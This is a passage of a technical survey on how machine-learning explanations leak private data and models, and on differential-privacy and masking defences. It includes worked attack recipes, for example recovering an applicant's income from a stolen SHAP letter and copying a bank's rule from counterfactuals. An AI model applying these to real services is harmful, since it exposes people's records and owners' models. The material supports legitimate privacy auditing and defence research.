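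Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack of this kind by Zhao and others (2021). The attacker's network receives the prediction and a heat map. One design, a U-Net, uses connections to carry the map's layout directly to the layers that reconstruct the image. This layout is lost if the map is flattened into a list of numbers. The attack reconstructed images better with heat maps than with predictions alone, and better still with a separate map for each class.

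The attack also improved when the service returned no explanation and the attacker estimated a heat map instead. If the attacker makes this estimate without seeing the private image, the map can't contain new information about that image, so the improvement must come from better use of the prediction and the attacker's background knowledge. Part of the gain from real heat maps may have the same cause.

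Image similarity is an imperfect measure of the harm. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can score well because the background matches, while a poor likeness of a face may still identify the person.

### Attributes the model never received

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained attack models to infer race and sex from feature attributions. In one setting, the classifier uses the sensitive attribute as an input. For example, if a bank's classifier codes women as 1 and men as 0 and gives sex a weight of 2, and 60% of applicants are women, the SHAP score for sex is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8 for every woman and 2 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.2 for every man. The sign alone therefore reveals the applicant's sex.

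In the other setting, the classifier never receives the attribute, in training or afterwards. The table gives the F1 score averaged over four datasets and four explanation methods. F1 combines the share of flagged people who belong to the group with the share of the group that the attack flags.

| What the attacker sees | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| All attributions, with the attribute as an input | 0.92 | 0.88 |
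| Only the attribution for the sensitive attribute | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Attributions for other features, with the attribute withheld | 0.83 | 0.77 |

These scores need to be compared with the group's share of the population, p, because flagging everyone gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.83 when the share is 71% and 0.77 when it is 63%. Duddu and Boutet chose the attack's threshold to maximise F1, which pushes a weak attack towards flagging everyone. They checked that their attacks beat random guessing, so the explanations do leak some information, but the average scores don't show how much.

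They also report that explanations worked better than predictions alone, and that adding predictions to the explanations didn't improve the results further. They infer that the classifier had memorised private information, since the sensitive attributes had little correlation with the other features. But a classifier that never received a person's race can't have memorised it. Its explanation comes from the other features, so it can reveal race only through patterns in them. An attacker who already has those features gains nothing in principle from the explanation, but one who has only the explanation may gain a lot.

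### Shared and stolen reports

Explanation reports therefore need protection even when they leave out the person's data. Luo and colleagues note that a company may send explanations to an outside firm for analysis and customers may share theirs on social media. Some tools print the person's data beside the Shapley values, so anyone who sees the report can read the data directly. A report with only the Shapley values looks safer, so people may handle it less carefully.

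Limiting queries doesn't stop this attack. The victim or a clerk made the legitimate query that produced the stolen report. The thief needs his own queries, which he can send as an ordinary customer, only to learn how explanations relate to values. That took two queries for the bank's linear model and about 100 in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. He can then decode 10,000 stolen reports from the same model without sending another query.

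### Explanations that return training records

Explanations that consist of influential training records pose a more direct risk to the people in the training data. An earlier version of the paper by Shokri and colleagues tests how much of a training set an attacker can collect from such explanations. Random queries soon stop producing new records, because a few unusual records influence decisions across most of the input space.

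In the researchers' attack, the attacker looks for queries that the records already found do not influence. They studied logistic regression, where a record has no influence on a query if the model would give the same score without that record. Setting the two scores equal gives one linear equation that the query must satisfy. Each record found adds an equation, so the attacker runs out of suitable queries after finding roughly as many records as there are features.

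A simpler attack submits a returned record as a new query, collects the five records that explain it, and repeats this with each of those. It recovers roughly the largest group of records that can all be reached from one another this way.

| Dataset | Features | Training records | Found by avoiding known records | Largest linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish images | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1,790 (99.4%) | 50 (2.8%) |
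| Adult | 104 | 2,000 | 92 (4.6%) | 167 (8.4%) |
| Hospital | 127 | 2,000 | 81 (4.0%) | 228 (11.4%) |

Small datasets with many features are therefore the most exposed to the first method. The simpler attack can't recover 1,568 of the 2,000 Adult records, because they never appear in another record's explanation. Unlike the other reconstructions, the recovered records contain no errors, because the service returns the records themselves, which an attacker could not get from population averages.

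### Counterfactuals that belong to someone

A counterfactual taken from the training data also reveals a real record, and the recipient may be able to tell whose it is. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2023) call this an explanation linkage attack. Suppose the bank shows the refused applicant the record of an approved customer, a 52-year-old dentist in the applicant's small town with savings of 2. If the town has only one dentist of that age, the applicant learns how much the dentist has saved and that the bank approved the dentist's loan.

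The leak is whatever the record adds to what the recipient already knew. The recipient knew the dentist's age and job, but could only have guessed at the dentist's savings from local averages. Removing names doesn't prevent her from matching the record to the dentist, because a combination of ordinary details can identify someone. If several customers share those details, she can't tell which one the record describes, but she still learns the dentist's savings if they all have the same amount.

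A counterfactual that changes only a few of the applicant's features is harder to link to a real customer, because most of the identifying details are the applicant's even if the new values come from that customer.

### The make-up of the training data

An attacker may want to learn a property of the whole training dataset, such as the share of women in it. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan call this distribution inference in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* and distinguish it from inferring one person's attributes. The attack works when models trained on differently composed datasets behave differently. An attacker could train some models on data with 30% women and others on data with 70%, then check which group's explanations are more like the target model's.

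Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to recover information about the data from explanations. In the earlier example, the SHAP score for sex was 0.8 for women and −1.2 for men. The difference between the scores is the weight, 2, and dividing 1.2 by 2 gives the share of women, 60%. Anyone who has one explanation for a woman and one for a man can therefore work out the share of women in the baseline data, which is often the training data or a sample of it. LIME's default bin edges similarly reveal the quartiles of its background data.

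The training records returned in explanations are a less reliable guide to the makeup of the whole dataset, because influential records tend to be unusual. If 40% of the returned records describe women, the share in the whole dataset could be quite different.

Such totals may not expose any individual, but they can reveal a company's customer base or show that a medical dataset contains few patients from a minority. The attacker gains more when the dataset differs more from public statistics. If half the bank's applicants are women, as in the general population, the explanation only confirms what the attacker would have guessed.

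## Measuring the risk before explanations are released

A bank can find out how much its own explanations would leak by attacking its own service before launch. It can't rely on published results for this, because leakage depends on the model, the data and the attacker. Oksuz and colleagues list what such an experiment should report, and much of their list is about keeping the comparison fair.

### The test, step by step

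1. Name the asset and the attacker. The asset might be the model, the list of people in the training data, an applicant's record or the decision itself. The attacker might be a customer, a rival with many accounts or a thief with a stolen letter.
2. Fix what the attacker has: his records and how closely they resemble the bank's, his knowledge of the model, and the number of queries he may send.
3. Run the strongest attack that uses only what the service would return anyway, such as the label.
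4. Add the explanation and change nothing else. The attacker may use it in any way he likes, but gets no extra queries or data.
5. Report the difference between the two results, with its uncertainty.

A weak attack in step 3 makes the explanation look more dangerous than it is, and a weak attack in step 4 makes it look safer. The attacker in step 3 may also compute his own explanations from the service's predictions.

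Counting queries requires care because one request for a LIME explanation makes the service run its model many times. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting both requests and internal model runs where possible, along with the size and precision of each reply.

### Three candidate releases

Suppose the bank returns only labels and is considering adding one kind of explanation. It could rank the features from most helpful to most harmful by their SHAP scores, give the scores themselves, or give the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance. The attacker knows that the classifier is linear, knows the average applicant's values (the SHAP baseline), and can submit any numbers. The last column of the table covers a thief who has already copied the rule and then steals the refused applicant's letter, which omits her data.

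| Returned with the label | Queries to copy the rule, 2 features | Queries to copy the rule, 100 features | What the stolen letter reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 20 | About 1,000 | She is below the threshold |
| Feature ranking | At most 20 | About 22 | Which feature counted more against her |
| SHAP scores | About 11 | About 11 | Her exact income and savings |
| Nearest counterfactual | 1 | 1 | A line on which her record must lie |

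The ranking does badly with 100 features, although Magara and colleagues found that rankings gave no systematic advantage. Their attacker used a ranking only to choose which features to change. In a linear model, a SHAP score is the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average, which an attacker can exploit.

If the attacker sets a feature to its average, that feature scores zero, so its place in the ranking separates the helpful features from the harmful ones. Two queries of this kind give the sign of every weight. The attacker then picks a reference feature and adjusts the other 99 until each ties with it. When two features tie, their distances from their averages give the ratio of their weights. Each query tests all 99 features at once, so ten replies narrow the possible range of each ratio about a thousandfold. The attacker can then use ten labels to locate the threshold.

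A bank that tried only the published attack would have judged the ranking safe to release. Showing only the top three features would reveal much less in each reply.

The table omits membership inference because the risk is small for such a simple rule, but a bank that uses a large neural network would need to test for it.

### Testing outputs together

Suppose the letter omits the applicant's data but prints her score of −3, her SHAP scores of −3 and −4, and the smallest change that would get her the loan, which is 0.36 more income and 0.48 more savings. The thief knows that the classifier is linear, that the bank measures the size of a change by straight-line distance, and that applicants average 2 on each feature. He has never queried the service.

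The suggested change points in the same direction as the weights and must raise her total by three points, so the weights are 3 and 4. Dividing the SHAP scores by the weights shows that she is 1 below average on both features, so her record is (1, 1). Her total is 7, which is three points short, so the threshold is 10. The thief now has both her record and the bank's entire rule, and he needed all three outputs to get them.

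A bank that tested each output separately would miss leaks that appear only when outputs are combined. Oksuz and colleagues therefore call for testing the prediction and each explanation, both separately and together. The combined test should include whatever the bank has already published about the same model, since an attacker may have kept it.

### A measure for each goal

For extraction, the bank should plot fidelity against the number of queries, with and without the explanation. The two curves show how much fidelity the explanation adds for a given number of queries, and how many queries it saves in reaching a given fidelity. Final fidelity alone may not show whether the explanation saves ten queries or millions.

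Fidelity should also be compared with a baseline. If the bank approves 98% of applicants, a model that approves everyone has 98% fidelity. Real applicants may never reach some branches of a decision tree, so anyone claiming to have recovered the whole model should also test the copy on inputs spread evenly over the input space.

For membership inference, the measure is the share of members found at a low false-positive rate. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) objects that this overlooks how rare members usually are. If a share π of the candidates are members, the share of flagged people who really are members is

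π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. The bank should therefore state the π it considers realistic.

To measure the risk of reconstruction, the bank should divide the attack's error by the error of the best guess without the explanation. A ratio of one means the explanation added nothing. The ratio is zero for the refused applicant's SHAP scores, which reveal her record exactly to a thief who has copied the rule. The bank should report the ratio for each feature, because an average can hide exact recovery of the most sensitive feature.

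For evasion, the measure is the total number of queries, including those used in failed attempts, divided by the number of successful flips. With a limit of 1,000 queries per attack, the label-only attacks by Quan and colleagues needed about 58,000 queries per flip without explanations and between 640 and 1,640 with input gradients. Counting only the successful attacks would hide most of this difference.

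For some inputs, no change within the allowed distance flips the classifier's decision, so a failed attack on them doesn't measure the attacker's skill. Ashtiani and colleagues account for this by defining a perfect attacker as one that finds such a change for every input that has one. They count the queries this takes as the set of inputs grows.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose the bank tests a membership attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. A false-positive rate of 0.1% allows one false positive, so a single unusual non-member can determine the threshold. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, to show the uncertainty in true-positive rates. For one false positive in 1,000, the 95% interval for the real false-positive rate is 0.003% to 0.56%. The bank would need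 10,000 non-members to expect ten false positives at a rate of 0.1%.

A few correct guesses can also be luck. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) calculates the chance that random selection would find as many members before making the permitted number of errors. If there are as many members as non-members and one error is permitted, the chance of drawing five members before the first non-member is about 1 in 32. An attack on the bank's sample must therefore find at least five members, or 0.5%, before its first error to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level.

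The bank also has to judge whether the difference between two attacks could be due to chance. Suppose the attack finds 20 of the 1,000 members without the explanation and 30 with it, at the same false-positive rate. If 15 members were found only with the explanation and 5 only without it, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If those numbers were 25 and 15, the totals would still be 30 and 20, but the probability would be about 15%. The bank therefore needs to record which members each attack found.

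Measuring the risk also requires more than one run of an attack. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) repeated attacks with different random choices on a target dataset of 30,000 records. For most attacks, as runs were added, the number of members that every run identified fell below 50 at a 1% false-positive rate and below 10 at 0.1%. Combining the runs found more members but also produced more false positives.

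### The most exposed records

An average over all records can hide a complete violation of one person's privacy. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that reveals only whether one particular person was in the training data. In a test on 50,000 records, any attack's true-positive rate would exceed its false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass.

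They found a similar gap in an ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a strong attack identified 4% of members overall but identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time.

Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend canaries, records designed to resemble the most vulnerable ones. The bank could invent 1,000 unusual customers, add a random half of them to the training data of a test copy of the model, and measure how well the attack works on only those 1,000. Using a test copy keeps the invented customers from influencing real decisions.

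Real customers may be more or less exposed than the canaries. To test one real record, the bank would have to train many models with it and many without it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would need 1,000 models without the record to expect one false positive. Researchers usually save effort by pooling the results for many records and applying one threshold to all of them. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shared threshold produces different false-positive rates for different records, which can distort conclusions about which defence is more private.

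The paper also identifies an error that exaggerates risk. Researchers often train each shadow model on a random half of one fixed collection of records. These models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would, so the variance of their outputs can be half what it should be. By the paper's formula, a true AUC of 0.70 would then appear as 0.77.

*Lost in the Averages* (2024) warns that risk can also be underestimated. A record's risk depends on the other records in the dataset, so averaging over many datasets wrongly labels a substantial number of records low-risk. The paper instead keeps the dataset fixed and varies only the random starting weights, whereas Jälkö and colleagues treat the variation between datasets as part of what the attacker doesn't know. A bank about to release a particular model should at least run the fixed-dataset test, since an attacker may know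 something about its other customers.

Reporting results by group is a supplement that requires less work. Babaei and colleagues sorted records by the model's confidence and found that their membership attack worked better on those near the decision boundary. The bank could also report results separately for small minorities and for applicants with unusual profiles.

### What labels can establish about local disagreement

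The bank may also want to know what fraction of decisions a small change could flip, which is the local disagreement D_r. Suppose it checks n random applicants and finds no flip within distance r of any of them. If D_r were 3/n, the bank would find no flips only about 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. With 1,000 applicants, the bound is 0.3%.

This holds only if the search around each applicant is exhaustive. If the search finds one in ten of the flips, the bound rises to 3%. The bank can't set a bound without knowing how many flips the search misses.

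For linear classifiers, the distance measure determines whether labels alone allow an exhaustive search. If there are two features and distance is the sum of absolute changes, the inputs within distance r of an applicant form a diamond, and a linear score is highest and lowest at its corners. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore query the applicant and the four corners. For the applicant at (1, 1) and r = 0.8, the bank refuses three corners but approves (1, 1.8), so a flip exists. At five queries per record, the earlier sample of 4,600 records would require 23,000 labels. With d features the diamond has 2d corners, so the method remains practical.

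With straight-line distance, the diamond becomes a disc, which has no corners. After any finite number of labels, a boundary that barely crosses the disc and one that barely misses it can both still fit all the labels. So no fixed number of labels is enough here, although Ashtiani and colleagues prove this only for auditors who choose queries without randomness.

Allowing some tolerance solves the problem. The auditor places a regular polygon between a circle of radius r and a slightly larger one, then queries its corners. If every corner gets the applicant's label, no input in the smaller circle flips the decision. If any corner gets a different label, some input in the larger circle does. Eight corners are enough when the larger radius is 10% greater, and 23 when it is 1% greater.

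Tolerance doesn't help with some classifiers, even very simple ones. Ashtiani and colleagues consider classifiers that approve exactly one point in the plane. The class has a VC dimension of only 1, but an auditor who never queries that point can't tell whether it is nearby. For the same reason, label queries alone can't rule out an isolated flip, such as a planted backdoor, in an unrestricted neural network.

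### How explanations speed up an audit

Auditors often have a narrower question, such as whether an applicant's postcode can change the decision. An auditor can test this by looking for two inputs that differ only in the chosen feature but get different labels. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculated in *XAudit* how many queries this takes.

Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs. If at least a share ε of all pairs would reveal the feature's influence, testing about 3/ε pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one. For an ε of 1%, that is about 300 pairs.

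For a linear classifier, an auditor can tell whether the chosen feature matters by checking whether it changes in one nearest counterfactual, measured by straight-line distance. That counterfactual changes every feature whose weight isn't zero. The test can fail if distance is measured as the sum of absolute changes. The bank's counterfactual for (1, 1) is then (1, 1.75), which leaves income unchanged, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that income doesn't matter.

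Anchors reduce the number of queries an auditor needs less reliably. An anchor is a range of feature values within which nearly all inputs get the same decision. In the worst case, it covers only inputs whose labels the auditor could already deduce, so it saves no queries. In experiments on the Adult income data with more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the model's weights to the same accuracy.

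For decision trees, the explanation is the path of comparisons that led to the decision. The auditor checks whether the chosen feature is on the path and, if not, changes another feature to reach a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were much lower.

| Data and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random pairs |
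|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The chosen feature was present in all these trees. Proving that a feature is absent can require exploring the whole tree. A feature on the path may also have no effect on the label, because some trees split on a feature and then give the same label on both sides. The auditor should confirm a finding by changing the feature and checking whether the label changes.

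These savings depend on the explanations being accurate. An auditor can check with one query that a counterfactual has a different label, but checking that no closer input has a different label can be computationally hard. Checking an anchor's claimed accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 18,000 samples, compared with the 300 pairs needed without explanations.

An explanation that speeds up an audit can also speed up an attack. The counterfactual that shows an auditor whether postcode matters also reveals every weight up to a common scale factor, which is enough to copy the bank's decisions. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient auditor has to extract part of the hidden model and suggest cryptographic proofs as a possible solution.

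However, explanations don't always help auditors and attackers equally. An auditor who finds the chosen feature after ten paths has seen only a small part of a tree with 1,158 nodes, while an attacker who wants an exact copy needs to see much more of it. The bank can measure both benefits by counting how many queries an explanation saves in the audits it wants to allow and in the attacks it wants to prevent.

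### Audits that do not query the model

A regulator or consumer group may have only the counterfactuals that customers received. The membership attack by Babaei and colleagues requires nothing else from the service. On their two smaller datasets, the attack worked best with 500 to 1,000 counterfactuals and 200 to 400 test records. On the larger datasets, it needed 5,000 to 10,000 counterfactuals and 1,000 test records.

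The evidence for the larger figures is weak. On the ACS income data, raising the number of counterfactuals from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate from 1.1% to 1.6%. With 500 members in the test, the increase amounts to two or three more people per run. An outside auditor would also need the organisation or some of its customers to cooperate, because measuring the attack's success requires knowing who some of the members and non-members are.

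The organisation can run a simpler check itself by counting how many counterfactuals exactly match a training record. Counterfactuals from the NICE generator matched an average of 0.76 training records each on the Adult data, while almost none matched on HELOC. Many people in Adult share a profile, so the organisation should also count matches with an equally large set of records it didn't use for training. The check suggests a leak only if the counterfactuals match more training records than unused ones.

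*Beyond Verification* (Sonna, Grastien and Benn, 2025) uses logic to check whether a decision reveals a private fact about a person to an observer who sees the decision and knows some of the person's features. The decision leaks the fact if the fact is true of everyone who could have the same public features and the same decision.

In one example, a university pays a supplement to tutors with a medical condition and to PhD students who are experienced or work extra hours. Experience and PhD status are public, while medical conditions and extra hours are private.

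- If a tutor who is not a PhD student gets the supplement, everyone can infer the medical condition.
- If an experienced PhD student gets it, the public features fully explain the decision and nothing leaks.
- If an inexperienced PhD student gets it because of a medical condition, nothing leaks either, because extra hours would also explain it.

Sonna and colleagues prove that a decision is safe in this sense exactly when some explanation fits the person's public features and omits the sensitive fact. Their program uses a logic solver to look for another possible person who has the same public features and decision but lacks the sensitive fact. Checking a whole model is very hard in the worst case, but they checked three classifiers on the German Credit data in under ten seconds each and found a leak in one. The sensitive fact was that the loan was not for a car.

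The check detects a leak only when an observer could infer private information with certainty. If 99 out of 100 inexperienced PhD students with the supplement had a medical condition, an observer would be almost sure about each of them, but the decision would still pass. The method also assumes that features are independent, so it does not account for clues such as a link between age and illness.

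The observer in this framework sees the decision but not the explanation. To cover the explanation as well, the auditor could require that the other possible person also receive the same one. If the university's letter gives the medical condition as the reason, no healthy tutor could receive that letter, so it reveals the condition, which the decision alone would have hidden. Running the check with and without this requirement gives a logical version of marginal leakage for a single person.

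### What a passed test leaves open

A system that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. *XposedMIA* (November 2026) introduced an attack that infers membership from counterfactual images, using a simple distance rule and no shadow models, so tests of an image service a month earlier would not have included it. Ben Hmida and colleagues found more leakage than earlier work simply by using a stronger attack. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences with better-adapted attacks on the most vulnerable records and found about ten times the leakage that the original evaluations had suggested.

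A successful attack proves that an attacker with the stated resources can do at least that much, within sampling error. The measured difference between attacks with and without explanations is less certain. If someone finds a better attack that uses explanations, the true marginal leakage is larger than the bank measured. If the better attack doesn't use them, the leakage may be smaller, as Magara and colleagues found for LIME's bin edges. The bank should therefore record the date of its test and every attack it tried, and repeat the test when the model, the explanations or the known attacks change. Limiting what any possible attack could achieve requires a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy.

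## Ways to limit leakage and what they cost

Differential privacy limits what any attack, including future ones, can learn about a single record in a dataset. It adds randomness to a calculation, such as training a classifier, so that the result would be almost as likely without that record. Other defences change the explanation or restrict who can get it. Most of these have no such guarantee, so how far they can be trusted depends on how thoroughly researchers have tested them with attacks.

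### The limit on membership inference

Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows for a small probability of failure, often one in 100,000.

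Suppose an attacker calls a person a member of the training data whenever the released model falls in some set S. If D contains her record, the probability on the left is his true-positive rate (TPR). D′ then lacks her record, so the probability on the right is his false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Swapping D and D′ and applying the definition to the outputs outside S gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − FPR − δ). The table shows the lower of the two limits for δ close to zero.

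| ε | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% FPR | At a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the cap is useless. An attack on such a model may still fail, but the guarantee isn't what stops it.

The guarantee also limits how sure the attacker can become. When δ is zero, an attack can multiply the odds that someone is a member by at most e^ε. If one candidate in 100 is a member, at most 2.7% of the people an attack flags will be members when ε is 1, but up to 60% when ε is 5. These limits hold for every record, including unusual ones whose risk doesn't show up in an average.

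DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network privately. At each training step, it limits how much any one record can change the model's parameters, then adds random noise to the combined update.

### When an explanation inherits the guarantee

If the bank calculates an explanation using only a private model and the applicant's own data, the model's privacy guarantee also covers the explanation. This is because, for a given applicant, any set of possible explanations corresponds to the set of models that would produce them, and the definition of privacy already covers that set. The guarantee holds for any number of explanations from the same model, so an attacker who repeats queries and averages the answers cannot exceed the cap on leakage.

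An explanation doesn't inherit the model's privacy protection if the explainer goes back to the private data. Averaging customer records to get a SHAP baseline does this, and so does copying values from a real record into a counterfactual. Those steps need their own protection.

Differentially private training does not protect the applicant whose decision the bank explains. Its guarantee covers records in the training set, and hers is used only in the query. Even if private training had produced the weights 3 and 4, someone who stole a letter with SHAP scores of −3 and −4 could still work out her income and savings.

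Oksuz and colleagues call for formal guarantees that cover the explained record. But such a guarantee would conflict with the purpose of an explanation, because it would limit how much the explanation could depend on the person's data. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no letter could be more than 2.7 times as likely for one applicant as for another. If someone with low savings had a 60% chance of being told that her savings were too low, someone with ample savings would need at least a 22% chance of being told the same.

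Private training doesn't keep the model secret either. A single nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance reveals a linear rule however the bank trained it.

### What private training costs

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with differential privacy, using ε between 0.5 and 8, then ran their likelihood-ratio attacks on the explanations. The attacks mostly did no better than guessing, but on CIFAR-10 they still succeeded slightly at ε = 8, and at ε = 2 for two of the explanation methods. The models stayed accurate, perhaps because they had learned from a large image collection before the private fine-tuning. The researchers did not test whether the explanations were still useful.

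*Explanations Leak* tested two networks without that head start and found greater drawbacks. One network used brain recordings to tell whether a person's eyes were open, and the other used Wi-Fi signals to identify a building.

| Accuracy | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 96% | 90% | 88% | 87% | 82% |
| Wi-Fi signals | 100% | 86% | 81% | 75% | 40% |

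Counterfactuals still raised the accuracy of a membership attack from 27% to 79% on the brain recordings at ε = 3. They came from NICE, which copies values from real records, so the model's differential privacy guarantee did not cover them.

The size of this effect is doubtful, though, because an attack that is right 27% of the time becomes right 73% of the time if the attacker reverses every answer. The attack without counterfactuals may have used its information badly.

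The same experiments suggest that training on fewer people's records can limit leakage with less loss of accuracy. By repeatedly adding the records the model was least certain about, the researchers matched the Wi-Fi model's 100% accuracy with 10% of the available data. An attacker can't expose someone as a member if the owner never used her record. However, when the researchers selected records this way before private training, the stated ε covered only the training and not the selection, which also depended on private data and had no noise added.

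### Private explanations

Some methods build privacy protection into the explainer. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, fit a linear model that imitates the classifier near the input being explained, much as LIME does. They fit it to m real records in repeated small steps and add noise to each step. They weight the records so that no single record can shift a step by more than a constant divided by m.

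Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the extra error is √n/(mε), where n is the number of features and m is the number of records. With 100 features and ε = 1, this comes to 0.1 for 100 records and 0.001 for 10,000. The method therefore suits organisations with many records and few features.

Patel and colleagues' privacy definition covers a sequence of explanations, so it accounts for an attacker who averages repeated answers, but each new explanation uses up part of a privacy budget. If each has ε = 0.1, 100 of them have a combined ε of 10 by simple addition, or just under 6 by a tighter standard formula. Patel and colleagues make the budget last longer by starting each calculation from explanations already released for similar inputs. They also describe a final phase that answers new queries from released explanations alone, without using more of the budget. In their experiments,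 making the underlying classifier more private made the explanations worse.

Adding noise to a published model to protect privacy can make its counterfactuals unreliable if the organisation still makes decisions with the exact model. *Robust Explanations for Private Support Vector Machines* (Mochaourab, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) studies a classifier whose owner adds noise to its weights before release. A counterfactual on the noisy model's boundary is about equally likely to fall on either side of the exact model's boundary, so it fails to change the actual decision about half the time.

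Their remedy is to search for the nearest input that has, for example, a 90% chance of getting the other decision from the exact model. On breast cancer data, these counterfactuals moved further from the patient as privacy increased, until they approached the average record of the other class and everyone got nearly the same explanation. An organisation can avoid the problem by making its decisions with the private model, but must then accept that model's errors.

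Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to use privacy noise to make a classifier harder to copy. They added the noise while training a network to generate counterfactuals, so that its output would look less like real records. Their attacker sent 1,000 random inputs and trained a copy of the classifier on the counterfactuals that came back. The noise made the copies less faithful, but also made the counterfactuals less useful to honest recipients.

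This defence may be weaker than the experiment suggests. The attacker in the experiment knew nothing about the population, so realistic counterfactuals probably helped partly by serving as a sample of it. The defence would do less to hinder an attacker who already had real records. Repeating a query would not average out the noise, because the owner adds it only while training the generator. But differential privacy for the training records does not limit how well someone can copy the classifier.

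### A guarantee for the whole explanation

Adding noise in the wrong place can leave an explanation both unreliable and unprotected. Yao and Zhao (2026), in *Where Privacy Belongs*, show this on graphs, which are networks of items such as people or research papers. The private fact is whether two items are linked. A counterfactual for one item lists links to delete or features to hide that would change its class.

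One way to limit leakage is to add noise to the graph before generating explanations. On a citation network, this changed the classifier's predictions for 60% of borderline items, and 37% of the resulting counterfactuals did not change the prediction when applied to the original graph.

Another option is to add noise to the finished counterfactual. The ε of 7.2 stated for the usual version applies to each entry separately. For the complete explanation, Yao and Zhao calculated an ε of 573 to 753. One extra link can lead the search for a counterfactual to a quite different solution, and modest noise can't hide the difference. In the worst case they found, an attacker could always tell whether the link was there.

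Their own method makes a random choice from a fixed list:

1. Using public information only, list the possible counterfactuals.
2. Give each one a score u between 0 and 1 on the private graph, mostly for whether it changes the class.
3. Pick one with probability proportional to e^(εu/2).

One extra link can change any score by at most 1, so it changes each candidate's weight, and the total of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of any outcome therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

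Yao and Zhao then attacked the method with the best possible test for a single release. At ε = 8, the AUC averaged 0.50, no better than guessing, and reached 0.59 for the worst pair of graphs. In more than 90% of the pairs, the extra link did not change the probabilities. The guarantee at ε = 8 permits much more leakage than this, so other graphs could leak more.

With 50% or 70% of the links already public, only 14–22% of the counterfactuals released for randomly chosen items changed the class. Even the best candidate on the list would have worked for only 15–25% of these items, so noise was not the main reason for the failures. For borderline items, 35–61% of the released counterfactuals changed the class. A recipient who gets a useless answer can ask again, but two releases at ε = 8 add up to ε = 16, which is a weaker privacy guarantee.

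### Clipping, masking and noise

Ben Hmida and colleagues give up formal guarantees to keep explanations closer to the originals. For image attributions, they clip extreme values, set weak values to zero and then add random noise. If an explanation method has its own settings, they tune those instead. With SHAP, for example, they can divide the image into fewer, larger segments.

They report that this cuts membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 members that an attack using only explanations identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The last column is for private training at ε = 8, with which the model lost about 10% of its accuracy.

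| Explanation method | Default | Changed explanation | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ProtoDash (representative examples) | 14.9% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Anchors | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |

Private training did little to reduce leakage from ProtoDash, which picks its examples from a dataset and so isn't covered by the model's privacy guarantee. Anchors still leaked a lot of information under both defences.

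The average utility loss reported for these changes, 3.3%, is a poor measure of how useful the explanations remain. Ben Hmida and colleagues measure utility as stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. An explanation that was identical for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. The 3.3% also covers only the eight of 45 combinations of method and dataset in which stability got worse. In most of the others it improved, partly because the added noise masked small differences.

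The reduction in leakage may not last either. The search for good settings looks for ones that defeat a particular attack. Several results are 0.0%, below the 0.1% expected from guessing, which suggests that the attack no longer suited the new explanations. An attacker who retrained the attack on the changed explanations might recover some of the information.

The experiments also leave out the threat of averaging. Suppose the bank adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each entry of the gradient (3, 4). If an attacker sends the same query 100 times and averages the answers, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The bank could store its first answer and repeat it, but the attacker could make tiny changes to the query to get fresh noise.

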